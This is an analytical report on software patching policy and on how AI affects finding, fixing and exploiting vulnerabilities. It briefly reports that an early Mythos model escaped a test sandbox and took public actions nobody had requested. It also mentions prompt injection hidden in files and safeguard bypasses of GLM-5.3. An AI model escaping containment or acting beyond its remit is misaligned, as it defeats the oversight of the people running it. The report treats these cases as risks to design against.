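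BOD 19-02 replaced the first directive in April 2019. It cut the limit for fixing critical flaws to 15 days and added a 30-day limit for high-severity ones. FedTech (2019) quotes a CISA official saying that average repair times soon fell below both limits, but those averages left out flaws that were still open.

### The KEV deadlines

All of these scan-based rules ranked flaws by severity, although attackers never exploit most of the severe ones. In November 2021, CISA's *BOD 22-01* created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog and required agencies to fix every flaw in it, on both internal and public systems. The default limit was six months for flaws with identifiers assigned before 2021 and two weeks for others. CISA granted no waivers, and an agency that couldn't fix a machine in time had to take it off the network.

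*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, by Edwards (2024) of the security-ratings company Bitsight, measured how well this worked. Bitsight scanned the internet-facing systems of more than a million organizations for about a fifth of the flaws in the catalog. Half of the KEV flaws it detected were gone within 175 days, compared with 621 days for other flaws. Both times are far longer than Qualys's 9-day median, probably in part because Bitsight's scans include organizations that don't use a vulnerability scanner. On average, organizations fixed 40% of KEV flaws by CISA's deadline. US agencies, the only organizations required to meet the deadline, were 63% more likely to meet it than others. If the others met it for about 40% of flaws, the agencies met it for about 65%.

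#### Deadline or selection

Flaws in CISA's KEV catalog would probably have been fixed faster than other flaws even without the catalog. CISA lists a flaw only if attackers have used it and a clear remedy exists. Such flaws also tend to get news coverage and urgent warnings from the software's maker.

Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?* reports that organizations fixed critical KEV flaws 2.6 times faster than other critical flaws, but medium-severity KEV flaws hardly any faster than other medium ones. The overall ratio is about 3.5, higher than the ratio for either critical or medium flaws, so some of it probably reflects a larger share of severe flaws in the catalog. The result for medium flaws also suggests that a listing alone isn't enough to make organizations hurry.

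Comparing agencies with other organizations is a better test, because both groups face the same catalog. But CISA had been scanning the agencies and setting them deadlines for years, so they may already have been faster at patching. If they were also 10 percentage points ahead on similar unlisted flaws, the KEV deadline could account for only about 15 of the 25 points between 40% and 65%. However, other organizations also use the catalog to decide what to patch first, and this comparison leaves out any benefit they get from it. The binding deadline probably sped up the agencies, but by less than the headline figures imply.

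### BOD 26-04

On June 10, 2026, CISA replaced both BOD 19-02 and BOD 22-01 with BOD 26-04. CISA (2026) said that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks. Agencies now have to answer four questions about each flaw on each machine:

- Can people outside the agency reach the machine over a public network?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can an attacker reliably automate the whole attack, from finding a target to breaking in?
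- Would the attacker gain total control of the software (or see everything on the system), or only partial control?

The answers set the time limit, as CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* lays out:

| Flaw | Internal machine, attack not automatable | Internal machine, automatable | Public machine, not automatable | Public machine, automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
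| Not in KEV, partial control | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days | 14 days |
| Not in KEV, total control | Next upgrade | 60 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| In KEV, partial control | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| In KEV, total control | 14 days | 3 days and a check | 3 days and a check | 3 days and a check |

The "check" is a search for signs of attackers who have already broken in, since a patch doesn't remove them. "Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, which could be years away.

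#### Two examples

ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) describes two old flaws that CISA added to the catalog in August 2026. The first, CVE-2019-1068, lets an attacker run programs on a server through Microsoft's SQL Server database. If the flaw gives an attacker total control of a server that anyone can reach from the internet, the limit is three days with a check, whether or not the attack can be automated. If the agency moves that server behind its firewall, the limit becomes 14 days, unless the attack can be automated.

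The second flaw, CVE-2015-3246, is in a Linux component called libuser. It helps someone who already has access to a machine take it over, so an attacker can't automate the whole attack with this flaw alone. The limit is 14 days on an internal machine, the same as CISA set. It would be three days with a check on a public web server, because the first question is about the machine, not the flaw.

Fixes for these flaws had existed since 2019 and 2015. CISA's guidance counts the deadline for fixing a known exploited vulnerability (KEV) from when the flaw is added to the KEV catalog, so an agency could meet a three-day deadline on a machine it had left unpatched for seven years.

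#### Whether three days is realistic

Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said CISA chose three days rather than 24 hours because agencies could meet that limit, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. CISA's analysis put only 1% of vulnerabilities in the three-day group, while more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) says these shares came from one large agency, so others may differ. Dropping most of the low-risk work is still a sensible way to free up time for urgent patches. The hardest cases will probably be routers and similar devices, which organizations already patch very slowly.

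Sorting the flaws also takes work. CISA answers three of the questions and leaves the agency to work out which machines are publicly accessible. But CISA's ratings for automation and control cover only 45.8% of known flaws, according to *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* by Garrity, whose company sells ratings for the rest.

A short deadline also leaves less time for others to discover that a patch is bad. If problems emerge at the rate Beattie and colleagues found, only about 11% would be discovered within three days, and 43% within 14. Agencies can limit the damage by patching a few machines first, but a three-day deadline allows only a short trial. Under BOD 22-01, CISA would remove a flaw from the catalog if the patch did more harm than the flaw, until the vendor corrected the patch.

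Restarting a machine to install a patch can erase evidence of a break-in from its memory. CISA's guidance therefore tells agencies to collect that evidence before patching and to finish both steps within 24 hours of the listing, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. A report on their findings is due within 72 hours.

Even a three-day deadline will often fall after the first attack. In figures that CISA published with the 2021 directive, attackers used 42% of exploited flaws on the day of disclosure and half within two days. A KEV deadline starts only after attacks have begun, but it can still protect the many agencies that attackers haven't reached. The three-day limit for some unlisted flaws is the most likely to get them patched before attacks begin.

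The deferrals carry some risk. Kevin Greene of the security company BeyondTrust told SecurityWeek that the four questions don't cover where a machine sits in a network or whether an attacker could use it to gain wider privileges. Attackers often combine several modest flaws, so one that an agency defers may still help an attacker. But agencies can't fix everything at once, and a flaw gets a shorter deadline if CISA adds it to the catalog.

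### Checking and enforcement

Agencies had to update their patching policies by August. They have until December 7, 2026 to start meeting the new limits in every case, so it is too early to judge compliance. CISA was also setting short deadlines before December, such as the one DiMolfetta reported for PHP2Shell.

The latest evidence on compliance with CISA's directives is discouraging. BOD 25-01 required agencies to adopt secure settings for their cloud services, including multi-factor authentication, by June 2025. Starks (2026), in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*, reports that 88 of 102 agencies had not adopted all the mandatory settings by the deadline, and 78 still hadn't in February 2026. At that rate, the number of noncompliant agencies would take nearly four years to halve. These figures overstate how much protection is missing, because an agency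 that lacked one setting counts the same as one that lacked them all. But changing settings is usually easier than replacing firewalls, so a shortage of equipment does little to justify the delay.

DHS's inspector general blamed CISA's lack of power to enforce its directives. BOD 22-01 also had no penalties for missed deadlines, according to SecurityWeek, so F in the formula above is mostly embarrassment.

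Weak checking also makes it easier for agencies to comply only on paper. *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs asked who would make sure that agencies really assess their risks, given the deep cuts to CISA's budget and staff. An agency can give itself more time to patch by recording a public machine as internal. CISA's scans can catch that mistake more easily than a wrong report about a machine deep inside the network.

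#### Suppliers face a stronger penalty

Companies that sell cloud services to the government must follow FedRAMP's matching rules from the same day, December 7. FedRAMP had planned to make these rules mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028, but chose the earlier date after CISA issued BOD 26-04. A company that isn't ready can keep its certification until March 7, 2027, under a corrective plan, which FedRAMP will show to all agencies. If the company still doesn't comply by then, FedRAMP says it will revoke the certification.

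Suppliers must assume that attackers can automate an attack unless the supplier has evidence otherwise, so the requirement applies even where CISA's ratings have gaps. Suppliers can reduce a flaw's urgency by blocking access to it from the internet.

The threat of losing government customers puts much more pressure on suppliers than a critical report does. But it works only if suppliers believe it, and small suppliers have more reason to believe it than large ones. FedRAMP, for example, authorized Microsoft's GCC High despite serious doubts because agencies already depended on it.

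### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

A deadline for owners to install patches is of little use if the maker never releases one. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 therefore puts duties on companies that sell software and connected devices in the EU, from home routers to business programs.

The reporting duty began on September 11, 2026. A company that learns of attackers using a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and give them more detail within 72. A final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The duty also covers products already on sale. Before the law passed, security researchers objected that a government collection of unpatched flaws would attract spies and criminals. That danger is real, and it is partly why the early reports contain little technical detail.

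The main duties start on December 11, 2027. Makers will have to fix flaws without delay and supply free security updates for as long as they expect people to use the product, which usually means at least five years. Where feasible, they must release security fixes separately from new features, so customers have less to test. Products must also install security updates automatically by default where suitable, but users can opt out. This default may shorten deployment lag more than any of the law's reporting deadlines, judging by how much it helped Windows users.

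The maximum fine for breaking the main duties is €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide sales, whichever is higher. That is large enough to matter even to companies that earn nothing from updating products they have already sold, as is the case with many Android phones.

The main duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act don't cover products that reached the market before December 2027, unless someone substantially modifies them. A router sold in 2026 could easily still be running in 2035 without updates. US medical device law has the same gap for older products. The EU act also excludes medical devices, cars and certified aircraft equipment, which come under other EU rules, and mostly exempts volunteers who give software away. It doesn't require businesses to install the patches they receive.

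### Patching rules for electricity companies

NERC, which sets reliability standards for North America's power grid, requires companies that own important control systems to check for new security patches at least every 35 days under its CIP-007 standard. They then have another 35 days to install each patch that applies or write a dated plan for reducing the risk in some other way. A patch released just after one check can therefore go uninstalled for 70 days, and longer if the company chooses a plan.

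The maximum penalty for violating NERC's security standards is more than $1 million per violation per day. In 2019 one power company agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations. The standards' time limits are looser than CISA's, but a rushed patch could interrupt the power supply, and some control systems can be taken offline only during planned maintenance.

The standard also requires a company to record a decision on every applicable patch, including those for flaws that attackers will probably never use. Staff may spend time documenting minor patches when they could be installing urgent ones. Something like CISA's four questions would let companies put off most minor patches, though NERC would need to check that they answered honestly.

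## Whether AI speeds up patching and IT operations

AI might give staff more time for patching, which a legal deadline doesn't do. It already finds flaws much faster than people do, and it writes many of the fixes. There is far less evidence that it can safely install them on running systems, which is often the step with the longest delay.

### Finding and confirming flaws

Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws it fixed in all of 2025. With a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, Mozilla then found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a later version.

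The public list of vulnerabilities is growing fast too. FIRST, an international association of security teams, expects about 66,000 new entries in 2026, up from about 48,000 in 2025, according to Atkinson's *Security Stagflation*. Some of the growth comes from one organization assigning numbers to a backlog of older flaws. Epoch AI, a research group, counted only reports from 21 well-known organizations, such as Microsoft and Google, to avoid unreliable ones. It still found a spike, and thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains some of it.

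Someone then has to confirm that each flaw is real. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for bug reports after weak and AI-assisted ones took up too much of their time. A strong model doesn't remove this work. Of the five flaws Mythos Preview reported in curl, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

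AI can also speed up patching by convincing people that a flaw is urgent, which seems to be the main way it helped with the two PHP2Shell flaws. According to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026), PHP's developers left one of the flaws unfixed in 2024, partly because they could not agree on how to fix it. Every option risked breaking existing websites, creating a new way to crash servers or forcing changes on many add-ons. After Calif reported its AI-assisted findings on August 11, 2026, fixing both flaws became the top priority, and the patch came out 71 days later.

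### Writing and testing the fix

The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US military research agency DARPA, tested whether AI systems could both find and fix software flaws. In the 2025 final, seven systems worked without human help on 54 million lines of code in which the organizers had planted 63 flaws. The systems found 54 of these and 18 real flaws that were already in the code, at an average cost of about $152 per completed task, as Atkinson reports. They fixed 43 of the planted flaws they found (80%) and 11 of the real ones (61%). A fix counted only if it stopped the attack and the program still passed its tests.

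Models have improved a great deal since then, so these rates are probably too low for today's systems. But the organizers also supplied the tests, and many real programs have few tests or none. AI can write more tests, but those tests may miss odd behavior that a customer relies on.

In October 2025, Google DeepMind announced CodeMender, an AI system that repairs code. Over the previous six months, it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, some with millions of lines of code. CodeMender tests its own changes, and a second AI component checks them for mistakes. Google's researchers still reviewed every fix before sending it to the maintainers, so the 72 fixes show what AI and human reviewers can do together. The count doesn't include any attempts that failed.

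### Approving, installing and checking

Before approving a patch, an organization has to decide whether the flaw affects it. Atkinson lists what it needs to know: whether it has the vulnerable component, whether its programs use the faulty part, whether an attacker can reach that part, whether the other conditions for an attack are present, and whether some other protection already blocks the attack. AI could gather most of this evidence in minutes, but that would help less if the patch then has to wait for a weekly meeting or the end of a change freeze.

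There is little public data on how often AI agents succeed at installing patches on live systems. In early 2025, IBM researchers released ITBench, a set of simulated IT problems. The best agents they tried solved about 14% of the tasks that involved diagnosing and repairing failing systems. Current models would probably do far better, but simulated repairs don't carry the risk of damaging a live system.

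Ordinary automatic updates already install a large share of patches without AI. AI would mainly help with machines that are harder to patch, such as those where the update fails or the software is too old. For example, Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable PHP systems might never get a patch, according to Greig. AI could rewrite an old website's code to run on a branch that PHP still supports, so that the owner can install the fix. This is mostly programming, which AI does well, so it may be more useful than having AI install patches.

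Scanners can usually check whether a patch is running. AI helps when the information is messier. For example, Anthropic uses Claude to look for fixes that maintainers released without announcing.

### What a tenfold speed-up saves

Suppose it takes 20 days to find a flaw and write the fix, 20 to test and approve it, and 40 to install it everywhere.

| What becomes ten times faster | Finding and writing | Testing and approval | Installation | Total |
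|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 days | 20 days | 40 days | 80 days |
| Finding and writing | 2 days | 20 days | 40 days | 62 days |
| Finding, writing, testing and approval | 2 days | 2 days | 40 days | 44 days |
| Everything | 2 days | 2 days | 4 days | 8 days |

Even if finding vulnerabilities and writing patches took no time, the whole process would still take 60 days. An organization could reach the same total by halving its installation time alone.

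Deployment lag, which excludes the time taken to find a flaw and write the fix, is 60 days in both of the first two rows. Finding flaws and writing fixes faster can still prevent attacks, because the fix comes out sooner.

The 44-day figure also depends on AI shortening the waiting as well as the work. If testing and approval take two days of work and 18 days of waiting for meetings and maintenance windows, making the work ten times faster saves less than two days, and the total is about 60 days instead of 44. If AI finds more flaws than the later stages can handle, queues grow and each fix takes longer.

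### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public for fear of misuse. The organizations make or maintain important software, and Anthropic wanted them to fix it before attackers got similar models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, reports that the organizations found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software in the first month. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical.

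Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects. The figures for high- and critical-severity flaws shrank at nearly every step:

| Open-source flaws by May 22, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| High or critical by Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic staff | 1,752 |
| Real | 1,587 |
| Real, and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical and reported to maintainers | 530 |
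| High or critical and patched | 75 |

The 530 flaws include some that Anthropic reported without checking, at the maintainers' request. Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed flaws. Some maintainers asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

High- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average. This presumably excludes the 455 reported flaws that were still unpatched, so the real average was probably longer.

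Companies fixing their own code did much better. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a tool that searches a company's code and proposes fixes, used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference to these companies not having to coordinate with outside maintainers, who are often volunteers. But it doesn't say how serious the flaws were or how many others the companies left open, so we can't calculate a success rate.

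#### Why so few patches

Anthropic gives three explanations for the 75. It was still early in the 90 days that maintainers usually get before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic was probably missing some patches that maintainers had released quietly. And maintainers were already overloaded.

Later figures make the first explanation look weak. They cover flaws of every severity, so they are higher than those in the table. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to the security mailing list post *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By November 2, it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reports without a known patch tripled from 1,499 to 4,458.

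The 90 days had run out by August 20 for all reports made by May 22. Even if all 629 patches were for those early reports, 61% of the reports would still have had no known patch in November. If the 245 reports Anthropic had withdrawn by about September were also all early ones, the share would be 53%. Uncounted patches may explain some of the missing patches, but overload is probably the bigger reason.

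#### The criticisms

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that there was "something fishy" about the data. He also objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, since publishing them would help attackers. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the company publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding and reveals the details later, so that anyone can check that the finding hasn't changed. But nobody can tell from a fingerprint whether a flaw is real or serious, so outsiders can't properly test Anthropic's claims or Schneier's until the details come out.

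Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, examined Anthropic's records nearly five months into the project. Anthropic had 26,153 findings by then, and its detailed list showed 202 of them (0.8%) as fixed. That percentage understates the maintainers' response, because they had heard about only a tenth of the findings and had fixed about 8% of those.

Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, more than twice as many as its detailed list. Claude also seems to overrate severity. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Maintainers may play down flaws in their own software, but the gap is large, and inflated ratings can lead to a minor flaw being patched before a dangerous one.

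Garrity's doubts about false alarms are less convincing. Garrity questioned Anthropic's claim that over 91% of its checked findings were real because the list had more withdrawn and duplicate reports than fixed flaws. But early figures will overstate the share of mistaken reports, since withdrawing one takes a single message and fixing a real flaw can take weeks.

Slow reporting also wastes work. In 18 cases, someone had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it. VulnCheck had noticed the same problem in June and compared it to an OpenSSL flaw that another company, AISLE, had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report.

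### The outages of November 2026

Several large organizations had outages within a week in November 2026. Many people suspected a cyberattack or AI, especially because flaws found by AI had set off a rush of patching the month before. Most of the explanations below come from *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

| Date | Organization | What stopped working | Stated cause |
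|---|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft | Email and other workplace services | In part, a failed server upgrade, which it traced to a hidden defect in a network fix |
| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Departures across the US, for over four hours | A new router that overwhelmed the network |
| November 16 | United Airlines | Departures, for about an hour | The failure of a tool for working out aircraft weights |
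| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Some transactions | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
| November 17 | Apple | The App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare | An internal update |
| November 17 | Marriott | Sign-ins to its website and app | An unspecified technical problem |
| November 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) | A classified internal network | Scheduled routine maintenance |

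The NSA's outage is the only one with a clear link to security patching. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had not come back up properly after PHP patching. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several sources who agreed, as did a source in Matishak's *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (2026). The disruption lasted three days, according to Matishak's *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (2026).

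It's less clear that haste caused the outage. It came 27 days after PHP released its fixes, which is not especially fast for such a dangerous flaw, and the NSA described the work as scheduled. The agency may still have rushed its testing, but nobody has said so publicly. In *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026), former security officials warn that pressure to fix flaws quickly can cause downtime. That is plausible, but the NSA outage is the only example in the table that might support it. Other downtime linked to PHP was deliberate, like the website shutdowns that Scribner (2026) describes in *Black October*.

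Microsoft, the FAA and Apple also blamed changes to their own systems, but none described the change as an urgent security patch. Microsoft had started rolling out its network fix in the summer, so the defect stayed hidden for months. Engineers watching the first machines for a day or two would probably have missed it.

One bad installation can delay many others. The FAA installed a new router at a remote site, and a contractor later said that incompatible routers had flooded the network with messages, according to AP's *Contractor reveals what triggered nationwide FAA ground stop* (2026). Richardson (2026) reports in *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure* that nearly 20,000 flights were cancelled and that the FAA stopped installing new routers.

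The government and most of the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that an attack had caused them. An unclassified CIA system suffered a cyberattack that month, but no public evidence links the attack to the outages. Microsoft said that neither AI nor AI agents caused its failure. The other companies have not given enough detail to rule out AI, but there is no evidence that it caused their outages.

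It isn't certain that outages became more common. Whittaker (2026), in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, notes that a longer Microsoft outage in September got less attention. Whittaker blames decades of neglect of old systems and the loss of staff who understood them. Losing those staff would also make patching riskier, because fewer people would know what a change might break.

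### Whether AI will clear the backlog

Optimists argue that old flaws will eventually run out. AI recently found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, and nobody will have to find that one again. If developers also use AI to check new code before release, fewer new flaws will reach users. Anthropic expects this in the long run but describes the present as a dangerous period in which people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly.

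As AI models improve, they may keep finding old flaws in software for some time. Opus 4.6 found 22 in Firefox, and a stronger model then found 271 in a version released soon afterward, so the first search had clearly missed many.

More flaws don't necessarily mean more urgent work. Atkinson cites a FIRST analysis in which only about 7% of the flaws disclosed in 2026 were either in the KEV catalog or had more than a 10% estimated chance of being exploited. The number that organizations really needed to patch had hardly risen. Atkinson largely accepts this but replies that somebody still has to pick out the 7%, and that the people doing this are falling behind. Analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database processed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, about 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell further behind. Since April 2026, they have given priority to known exploited flaws, critical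 software and software the government uses.

The amount of work needed to install fixes also depends on how software makers package them. A company that updates Firefox once gets all the fixes in that version, whether there are 20 or 271. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times its usual number of patches into one release. Customers may need longer to test such a large release, but they don't need five times as many maintenance windows. The workload grows much faster if software makers issue a separate emergency patch for each urgent flaw.

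For now, AI is probably adding work faster than it removes it for open-source maintainers, whose backlogs of unfixed flaws keep growing. Companies that write and run their own software have a much better chance of clearing their backlogs, because they can use AI to find a flaw, fix it and release the new version themselves. Organizations that depend on other companies' software are somewhere in between. Their backlogs could grow even if every software maker used AI perfectly, because thousands of customers may each have to install a single new patch.

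### Trusting AI with installation

An organization could reasonably let AI install a patch if the expected cost of its mistakes is lower than the cost of waiting for people to do it. Suppose AI cuts installation from 40 days to 4. If an attacker has a 0.01% chance per day of using the flaw, and a break-in would cost $10 million, the 36 days saved are worth

36 × 0.0001 × $10 million = $36,000.

If a failed installation costs $2 million, AI is worth using only if it adds less than 1.8 percentage points to the chance of failure. If the organization can undo a bad patch quickly and a failure costs only $100,000, the limit rises to 36 percentage points. The numbers are invented, but this example illustrates how a reliable rollback could do more to make AI installation acceptable than a small improvement in the AI itself. An organization has little reason to accept any extra risk for a flaw that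 attackers will almost certainly never use.

The organization also needs evidence of how often the AI fails. An agent that has installed 300 patches without a serious problem could still have a failure rate of about 1 in 100. Showing that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 such installations on similar systems. Vendors could help by publishing their agents' failures as well as their successes, including cases where a person had to step in.

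An agent that performs well on average can still cause a rare disaster, so its permissions should limit what it can break. It could patch a small group of machines and then have to stop until a separate program confirms that they are working. The agent should not be able to change that program or delete its own logs. Atkinson describes a test in which researchers told an early version of Mythos to try to escape from a restricted environment and contact a researcher. It found an unintended route to the wider internet and then took public actions nobody had asked for. An agent that can change servers is also a valuable target, because an attacker who tricks it with instructions hidden in a file could use its permissions.

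Web servers that share the same work are a sensible place to start using an AI agent for patching. If one of ten fails after a patch, the other nine can keep the website running while the agent restores the old version. Patching a router at a remote site is much riskier, because a failed update may cut the connection the agent needs to undo it.

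## What the record predicts for AI-enabled defenses

An AI-enabled defense has to reach the systems that need it before attackers can use comparable AI against them. Attackers have recently had to wait four to seven months for a freely available AI model that hacks about as well as the best commercial ones. They may need only days to exploit a particular flaw, and they sometimes start before a patch exists.

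### How soon attackers use a flaw

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Google's security company Mandiant, estimates that the mean time-to-exploit was −7 days in 2025, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the patch's release. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and −1 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. An older Google Cloud analysis explains that analysts count the days from a patch's release to the first attack they can date. They call their estimates conservative because attackers may have used a flaw before anyone noticed.

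A mean of −7 days doesn't imply that attackers usually arrive a week before the patch. It combines zero-days, flaws that attackers use before a patch exists, with flaws they use only afterward. Suppose 70% of flaws are zero-days, attacked 20 days before the patch on average, and attackers reach the other 30% after 23 days. The mean is then

0.7 × (−20) + 0.3 × 23 ≈ −7 days,

but users still have about three weeks to install nearly a third of the patches. The timings are invented, but the split is close to Mandiant's for 2023, when 97 of 138 exploited flaws were zero-days, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Of the other 41, attackers used 5% within a day of disclosure and 29% within a week, according to prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*.

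Outliers can also change the mean a lot. Mandiant's figure for 2023 was five days, but prog.world reports that this excluded 15 unusually late cases and would have been 47 days with them. The long decline since 2018 is probably real, but a change of a few days from one year to the next may mean little. Google Cloud counted 90 zero-days in 2025, slightly fewer than in 2023, so a surge in zero-days doesn't seem to explain the latest drop.

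Faster patching can help only against attacks that come after the patch, and AI has made attackers much quicker at building those. A patch reveals roughly where the flaw was, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new. Turning that comparison into a working attack used to take rare expertise. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built working attacks from eight of them without help. From 21 patches to the core of Windows, it built eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

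Attackers can now do some of this with a model they can download. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment with GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mozilla publishes Firefox's source code, so its fixes are visible before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into attacks that could steal saved passwords from anyone who loaded a web page. It did this for six Firefox releases at about $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Software that people have to patch by hand stays exposed for longer than Firefox, which updates itself.

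### How soon attackers get the best models

Companies that sell the strongest models restrict their use for hacking. An attacker who can't get around the restrictions can wait for an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, modify and run. Its developer can't monitor what people do with it or take it back.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured this wait in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the two leading open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tests of particular skills, and the seven-month figure from simulated attacks on whole networks. AISI has fewer of those simulations and treats them as weaker evidence.

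In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models and estimated that it was six to seven months behind. This doesn't show that the gap has grown again, because the tests differ. But AISI had warned that its estimate might not hold after April, when the best closed models improved sharply.

Defenders with access to Mythos Preview had a head start of less than five months. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. On August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the downloadable version for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was good at building complete attacks on its own, and that simple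 tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but US government testers also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

The next lag in adopting defenses has already begun. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A real company would be harder to break into, because in the test OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model some help. If open models stay six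 to seven months behind, attackers could download a model with similar abilities by about the middle of 2027.

The head start could be shorter, for example if someone steals a closed model or a government builds its own. It could also be longer in practice, because criminals need time to fit new tools into their work. Kutscher doesn't consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and attributes most of them to human and systemic failures.

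### What a 180-day head start buys

Suppose a defense becomes available today and attackers get an equally good model in 180 days. With a half-life of h days, the share of systems still unprotected on day 180 is 2^(−180/h). The last column adds a 9% tail.

| Half-life | Unprotected on day 180 | With a 9% tail |
|---|---|---|
| 43 days | 5.5% | 14% |
| 1 year | 71% | 74% |
| 2 years | 84% | 86% |

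These half-lives are only illustrative. Verizon's 43 days is a median per organization, not a half-life for machines, and two years is a round number for a defense that organizations have to buy and get approved.

The tail more than doubles the exposure in the fast case and hardly changes it in the slow one. The best use of the last few months is therefore to find the machines everyone has missed if the defense is a patch or an update, and to get more organizations started if it is a new product. Doubling the head start has the same effect as halving the half-life, but even a 360-day head start would leave 74% of systems unprotected in the slowest case.

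The formula assumes that installation begins on the first day. An organization that spends 120 days choosing and testing a tool has 60 days left to install it. With a 43-day half-life, that leaves 38% of its systems unprotected, or 44% with the tail. For an organization that starts installing at once, the figures are 5.5% and 14%.

In practice, organizations also install fixes in scheduled batches. Omelchenko compares processes with the same 30-day average delay and calculates how much pressure from adapting attackers each can withstand before the attackers outpace the fixes. Patching every two months withstands about 17% less pressure than continuous patching, and patching monthly withstands about 5% less. The smooth curve therefore slightly overestimates the resilience of organizations with long gaps between maintenance windows.

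### Matching AI-enabled defenses to past rates

How fast an AI-enabled defense spreads will probably depend less on the AI than on how it reaches its users.

| AI-enabled defense | Closest cases | Pace in those cases | Likely state after 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service that a provider runs or updates | Chrome's automatic updates | 97% of active users in 21 days | Protects nearly all active users |
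| Update to a security tool that a company already has | Patches for known exploited flaws | Median of 43 days per organization | Protects most machines but misses a tail |
| New tool that a company must choose and set up | Optional multi-factor authentication | Under 10% of Google accounts after seven years | Protects a small minority |
| New tool for government systems | FedRAMP before its reforms | Two to three years for approval | Mostly waiting for approval |
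| Change to certified safety equipment | TCAS II version 7.1, the Limerick nuclear plant | About seven years from standard to deadline, 39 months for one license review | Not installed |
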